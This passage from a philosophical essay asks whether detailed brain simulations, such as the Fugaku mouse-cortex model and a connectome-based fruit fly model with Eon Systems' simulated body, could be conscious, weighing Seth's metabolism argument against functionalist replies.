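Anyone who does deny it has to appeal to the last column of the table. For metabolism, the question there is whether the process sustains the system that carries it out. In a living neuron, the pumps keep the cell alive and can run only while it is alive. In the program, $A$ can fall to zero while the processor works exactly as before, and the programmer can revive the simulated neuron by entering a new value. If the computer loses power, the calculation stops, however much simulated ATP is left. So the simulated metabolism does not sustain the simulated cell, the program or the computer. By this standard, the simulation lacks the "skin in the game" that Seth attributes to living systems.

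According to this answer, a simulated brain lacks a process that keeps its own material in existence. This is more specific than Searle's rainstorm example, and one can check whether a machine has such a process. Bishop and Nasuto, who also tie consciousness to metabolism, point to the same kind of process. But *Can artificial systems become conscious?* objects that a physical difference between real and simulated regulation does not by itself show that biology is necessary. One still has to explain why experience should depend on a process of this kind.

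An engineer could supply some of it by adding a switch that cuts the computer's power whenever $A$ reaches zero. The simulated neuron's fuel would then affect whether the machine keeps running, as well as the numbers it calculates. It seems strange to think that installing the switch could give the simulation feelings, especially if $A$ never gets near zero and the switch never moves. A biological naturalist can reply that the machine still does not build or repair itself. But a more advanced robot might find its own energy, make its own spare parts and replace its own processor. Seth could accept such a robot as alive in the relevant sense. The objection to computers would then be that nobody has yet built one that maintains itself, rather than that they calculate.

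Seth's best reason for thinking self-maintenance matters is that feelings are good or bad. Lack of oxygen is bad for an animal because it threatens the animal's existence, whereas nothing is bad for a spreadsheet. This may explain why some states are worth avoiding, but it doesn't yet explain why the animal feels them. Lack of water is bad for a cactus too, but Seth does not claim that cacti suffer. He thinks consciousness may also require an organism to combine many signals from the body and the world to guide action. That requirement looks like functional organisation, which a simulation might have, so he needs an argument that this organisation produces no feeling when it regulates only simulated needs.

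### How anyone could find out

If metabolism matters to experience apart from its effects on signalling, no subject's report can reveal it, for the same reason as with the dynamic clamp. *Does consciousness require biology?* asks how a scientist could test such a claim, and the question applies equally to fields and transmitters. Psychedelic drugs, for example, bind to transmitter receptors and change experience dramatically, but they also change how neurons respond.

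This makes the view hard to confirm, but not false. A functionalist who says a simulation without metabolism feels something can't confirm that from its reports either. Seth hopes the case will become stronger indirectly, as biologists use facts about living bodies to explain and predict more features of experience. Such success would help show that metabolism shapes human experience. But metabolism and signalling always occur together in a human body, so a functionalist could attribute the same success to the signals.

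Schwitzgebel has two further objections to the idea that a system could match an animal's abilities and still feel nothing. One is that humans are unlikely to be among the few intelligent species in the universe made of the right material for consciousness. This counts heavily against tying consciousness to particular proteins or to sodium, but much less against Seth's view. Creatures that evolved would presumably feed, repair themselves and resist decay, whatever their chemistry, so Seth can regard them all as conscious and still exclude a computer that does none of these things.

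Schwitzgebel also objects that consciousness would lose its importance in psychology. If a machine can learn, plan and cooperate without experience, it is unclear what experience does for us. A biological naturalist can answer that experience may cause our behaviour even if something else could cause the same behaviour. Muscles move our legs, even though electric motors could move them too. Similarly, feelings might guide an animal's behaviour through its living processes, while a computer produces the same behaviour by calculation. This answer is consistent, and it fits Block's distinction between a role and what fills it. However, we can examine a leg to see whether a muscle or a motor moves it. But we can find ions in a brain and numbers in its simulation and still not know whether the simulation produces its behaviour without feeling.

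## Simulations of a mouse cortex and a fly brain

Nobody has yet built the perfect brain simulations that these arguments imagine. In 2025, a Japanese and American team used the supercomputer Fugaku to run one of the most detailed simulations of a mammal's brain, covering a mouse's whole cortex. Its neurons are elaborate, but the wiring between them is estimated. Another team has modelled almost the whole brain of a fruit fly from a map of its actual connections, though the model's neurons do little more than add up their inputs.

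### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The developers' announcement, the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (November 2025), describes a simulation with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions. *CerebroSim* (2026), which reviews earlier simulations, reports nine million neurons and a run on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes. That is about 62 neurons per node, or little more than one for each of a node's 48 processor cores.

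Each simulated neuron is a branching tree of hundreds of compartments, and the program calculates a voltage for each compartment. Only the cell body has channels that open and close, and Hodgkin–Huxley-type equations describe them. *Responses in fast-spiking interneuron firing rates to parameter variations* lists ten kinds of channel in three neuron models of this type, including one sodium channel, two calcium channels and several potassium channels. The dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's input, conduct voltage only passively, like leaky cables. In a living cortex, many dendrites also have channels that open and close, and can produce local spikes.

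The neuron models come from recordings of real cells. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types* (Gouwens, Berg and colleagues, 2018) describes models of 170 neurons, each based on the cell's shape and electrical responses. A search program tried many combinations of channel densities and refined the best ones. According to the Allen Institute's *Perisomatic Single Neurons*, the search used only the cell's responses to steady currents of one strength. The modellers then gave each model the other stimuli that the living cell had received and compared its responses with the cell's. The cells came from the mouse's primary visual cortex, so the simulation may also use models of visual cortex neurons in many of the other 85 regions.

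The wiring has a weaker basis because the team used the Allen Connectivity Atlas, which shows which regions send fibres to which, but not which neuron connects to which. Software fills in the individual connections using rules about populations of neurons. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the documentation for the public version of the simulation program, says that this version places synapses at random wherever the rules allow. This version also replaces each neuron's real output fibre with a simplified one, uses a single type of synapse equation and accepts only constant currents as input.

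Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds, and at that rate a simulated day would take about a month. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. He warned that being able to run such a model does not make it "complete or accurate". This model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond) and no detailed sensory input.

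The team showed that a supercomputer can run a model of this size and detail. The model's individual neurons have passed tests against living cells, but the announcement describes no comparison between the whole network's activity and recordings from a mouse. Such comparisons are possible. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes a smaller model that reproduced the results of five published studies of rodent sensory cortex.

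The announcement is much bolder, calling the model a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex", with neurons that behave "just like their living counterparts", and suggesting its use to understand consciousness. But no mouse ever had this set of connections, so the model isn't a copy of any actual mouse's cortex.

### A fly brain from its wiring diagram

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers traced the fruit fly's from electron microscope images of thin slices of brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a working model of 127,400 neurons with about 50 million synapses. Each neuron follows two equations:

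$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g-(v-V_{rest})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}.$$

Here $v$ is the membrane potential, $V_{rest}$ is −52 millivolts and $g$ is the combined input from other neurons. The voltage drifts back towards rest with a time constant $T$ of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. When $v$ reaches −45 millivolts, the model counts a spike and resets $v$ to −52. After 1.8 milliseconds, the spike adds 0.275 millivolts to the receiving neuron's $g$ for each synapse connecting the two neurons, or subtracts that amount if the synapses are inhibitory.

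Suppose one neuron has 100 excitatory synapses onto another. A spike in the first neuron adds 0.275 millivolts to $g$ for each synapse, or 27.5 millivolts in total, but most of this fades before it can affect $v$, which rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. The second neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so two spikes arriving together would be enough, but one would not. Nothing in the model corresponds to an ion channel, and a spike has no shape or duration. Shiu and colleagues were free to adjust only the 0.275 figure, and took the other numbers from earlier work.

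They tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or feeding tube. A motor neuron called MN9 helps lift the proboscis. When they made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

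Shiu and colleagues then bred flies in which light could activate a chosen type of neuron, and tested 106 types. The model predicted that 11 of them would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types (95%), but predicting that no type would make the fly lift its proboscis would have been right about 92 of them (87%).

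The surprising predictions are better evidence. One group of taste neurons was thought to attract flies to weak salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Both predictions were correct. The model was also tested on grooming, which flies begin when something touches their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same grooming neuron, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from living flies agreed. Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were right, or 84% without the test of 106 types.

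### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated fly body with 87 joints. In its video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The program runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, moves the body for 15 milliseconds and repeats the cycle.

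The brain model only signals "forward", "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, which engineers had already trained to imitate real flies, work out the leg movements. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord do this in a living fly, and the simulation has none of them. Eon's engineers also chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. They admit that activity in the simulated fly's visual system is mostly "decorative", because it has little influence on what the fly does.

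Eon's publicity gave a different impression. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly". In its announcement, as reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon attributed the behaviours to the emulated brain's own dynamics and said the brain model had predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure may come from the test of 106 neuron types, in which 101 predictions (95%) were correct. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, told The Transmitter (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*) that it was fair to say this was not a full copy of a fly.

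The same article describes an experiment in which Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues connected a simulated fly body to the connectome of a nematode worm, which has only about 300 neurons. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Preserving Hope similarly argues that Eon's video would look much the same if a short list of rules, such as "if dust, groom", replaced the brain model. The body's behaviour is therefore very weak evidence that the brain model works like a fly's brain. Shiu and colleagues' earlier tests on living flies are much stronger evidence.

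The wiring may still help to control a body. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly connectome as the structure of a controller and trained it to move a simulated fly. The controller needed less training than the other networks they tried. This shows that the wiring is useful for learning to walk, but a trained controller may not walk the way a fly does.

The table compares what the models contain. Eon's fly uses the same kind of brain model as Shiu and colleagues' simulation, so the two share a column.

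| Feature | Mouse cortex | Fly brain |
|---|---|---|
| Ion channels | Several kinds, at the cell body | None |
| Dendrites | Detailed branches, without active channels | None |
| Plasticity | No | No |
| Neuromodulators | No | No |
| Glia | No | No |
| Electric fields between cells | No | No |
| Metabolism | No | No |
| Body | No | Only in Eon's version, with ready-made controllers for movement |

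### Is there a layer of software in the brain?

The mouse model is more detailed than the fly model inside each neuron, but less accurate about which neurons connect. A larger simulation isn't necessarily more detailed. *CerebroSim* mentions a "human-brain-scale" model with 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, or about six million neurons per processor. Asking how detailed a simulation must be therefore means asking what it can leave out, and the answer may differ for wiring, channels and chemicals.

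Preserving Hope compares a faithful brain emulation to a program that lets a laptop play games made for an old Nintendo console. The program reproduces the console's logic, so the games work the same way even though the laptop's circuits are different. This is possible because engineers designed the console so that small changes in voltage or temperature don't affect its logic. The console's software is separate from its hardware in the sense that anyone who knows the game's current state and which buttons the player is pressing can work out the next state without knowing anything else about the circuits.

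In the forum essay *Is the mind a program?*, Euan McLean argues that the brain has no separate layer of software. If the brain's software consisted of spikes and connections, these would be enough to predict the next spikes. But whether a neuron fires also depends on its chemical state, its energy supply and transmitters that drift in from elsewhere. A modeller can add these, but they depend on further processes, such as which genes the cell is using. McLean is disputing the practical claim that a coarser simulation running in real time would have the brain's experience, which may be false if there is no separate layer of software.

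The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend a related view that they call biological computationalism. They accept that brains compute, but in a very different way from digital computers. Spikes are separate events, but they arise from voltages and chemical concentrations that change continuously. Small-scale and large-scale processes also affect one another, and the need to save energy shapes them all. Milinkovic and Aru conclude that one cannot separate the brain's algorithm from its physical processes and run it on something else. They allow that a machine made of other materials might be conscious, provided it computed in the same way.

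The fly model's mistakes give some support to the claim that spikes and connections are not enough. Silencing Usnea neurons reduces feeding in living flies but makes no difference in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that these neurons work by releasing neuropeptides, small proteins that can act on distant cells and do not appear in a wiring diagram. When they disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides, only in the Usnea neurons, the flies also fed less. The model also failed with Phantom, a neuron that seems to promote feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model is silent until it receives input, so there was no inhibition for Phantom to remove.

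But the model got most of its predictions right without neuropeptides, channels or dendrites, so a coarse description can be useful even without a perfectly clean layer. Its mistakes also showed what to add, and a programmer could include neuropeptides and some background activity without simulating every molecule in the fly. McLean's argument gives a reason to expect a long list of additions, which is a serious problem for running a human brain at normal speed. It doesn't show that the list is endless, or that a simulation with all of the additions would lack experience.

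### How much error can a brain tolerate?

Defenders of coarser simulations can point to noise in the brain. Ion channels open and close partly at random, and a spike often arrives at a synapse without releasing any transmitter. People stay conscious with a mild fever or after drinking coffee, though both change how neurons respond. If experience depended on the exact state of every channel, it could hardly be as stable as it seems. A simulation whose errors are smaller than the brain's own variation should therefore be good enough.

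A simulation of this kind would soon diverge from the brain it started from, as two identical living brains would from each other. This matters for predicting what a particular mouse will do next week, but less for whether the simulation is conscious.

However, tolerating a small change in a process is different from doing without it. A neuron can function with a little less ATP than usual, but not with none. Noise in a living fly makes the amount of neuropeptide vary from moment to moment, whereas Shiu and colleagues' model has no neuropeptides. The appeal to noise therefore justifies rounding a number in a simulation, but does not by itself justify leaving out a whole process.

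A modeller can sometimes replace a process with a constant, as Hodgkin and Huxley did with the sodium gradient, which barely changes during a single spike. Whether this works depends on how much time the simulation covers. Leaving out plasticity may make little difference to one simulated second of a resting cortex, though some synapses change strength even within a second. Over a simulated day without plasticity, the mouse would learn nothing and form no memories. The appropriate grain may therefore be coarser for a brief experience than for a lasting mind.

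Kanai and Ma give a more exact condition for when an imperfect match is enough. Suppose we could measure how much two systems differ in organisation and how much they differ in experience. Their condition is that the difference in experience never exceeds a fixed multiple of the difference in organisation. If this holds, a simulation whose organisation is close enough to a brain's must also have experience close to the brain's.

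This rules out sudden jumps in experience. In the equation that Sebastián and Martínez proposed for fading experience, losing a tiny number of neurons can make vividness fall from 0.71 to 0, so no fixed number would work. Kanai and Ma assume that consciousness is more stable than this but don't claim to have shown it. They add that if a small physical difference can greatly change experience, the measure of organisation has to include that difference.

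Nobody knows how to measure either kind of difference for a real brain. The fly model's 91% score doesn't measure organisation, because it depends on which predictions the experimenters chose to test. The condition also doesn't identify the right grain, which Kanai and Ma leave open. A neuroscientist explaining feeding can pick the coarsest model that predicts it correctly, but for consciousness there is no agreed result that a model has to predict.

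### Are these two simulations conscious?

Computational functionalists need not say that either system is conscious. Neither model has the full functional organisation of a brain, so Chalmers's principle does not determine whether they are conscious. They could still be conscious if some simpler computation is enough, and whether it is depends on the theory of consciousness one accepts.

The global workspace theory, for example, ties consciousness to broadcasting across the brain. When Shiu and colleagues activated the fly model's sugar-sensing neurons at 200 spikes a second, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons responded, or about one in 280, which does not look like wide broadcasting. The mouse simulation has more activity, but no detailed sensory information to broadcast. The theory Gidon, Aru and Larkum mention, about how certain cells in the cortex combine their inputs, gives another reason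 for doubt. Active channels in the dendrites do much of this combining in a living cortex, and the simulated neurons lack them.

Researchers disagree about whether flies are conscious, so even an exact copy of a fly's organisation might have no experience. The case for consciousness in mice is stronger, but it concerns the whole animal, and a cortex alone may not be enough. According to Arkhipov, the whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, seven times as many as the cortex.

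Kanai and Ma would also ask where the system ends. If experience depends on the body as well as the brain, a simulation has to include a body with the right connections to the brain. Eon's fly has a simulated body, but its ready-made controllers replace most of those connections. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a 2026 map of the fly's entire nervous system, which suggests that local circuits control much of its behaviour. Adding the missing nerve cord would therefore change how the simulated body and brain are connected, as well as how well the fly walks. Kanai and Ma also say that a connectome stored in a file is not even a candidate for consciousness, because nothing is happening in it.

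Biological naturalists deny that either simulation is conscious, and adding more detail to the simulations would not change their minds. On Seth's view, a conscious system must keep itself alive. If Eon's fly never reached the banana, it would not starve, because the model includes neither hunger nor a need for food. Adding both would only give the program more numbers to calculate. Block and Godfrey-Smith could each name something else that is physically missing, such as the release of transmitters or large-scale electrical rhythms.

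Proponents of IIT would look at Fugaku's circuits instead of the simulated neurons, and would probably conclude that the computer is no more conscious when it simulates a cortex than when it forecasts the weather. Fugaku has almost one core for every simulated neuron, but the same objection applies to each core because it is itself a stored-program computer.

### Why a better match would not settle the question

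Even if Eon's simulated fly eventually did everything a real fly does, its behaviour might come from its body and training rather than its wiring. Work on the worm's connectome has already shown how easily a suitable body and enough training can produce convincing movement. Experimenters could rule out this explanation by checking whether the simulated fly fails in the same way as a living one when they silence the same neuron, and whether shuffling the connections ruins its behaviour. If it passed, they would have good evidence that the simulation shares the fly's organisation, at least for the behaviours tested. They would still not know whether that organisation is enough for experience, so biological naturalists could accept all the results.

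The same is true of a match in brain activity. The mouse simulation might produce exactly the rhythms that electrodes record from an awake mouse, but so would a replayed recording, even though its neurons don't influence one another. Experimenters would therefore also have to disturb the simulation and see how it responds. They could imitate the magnetic-pulse test that doctors use on patients with brain injuries.

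A good enough model of an awake cortex should score high on this test, whether or not it feels anything, because the score depends only on the pattern of the response. Doctors trust the test in patients because researchers first tried it on people who could say whether they had been conscious. Researchers cannot calibrate it this way for simulations. Even a simulated human brain that could talk would not help, because, as Harnad argued, it would report feelings whether or not it had any.
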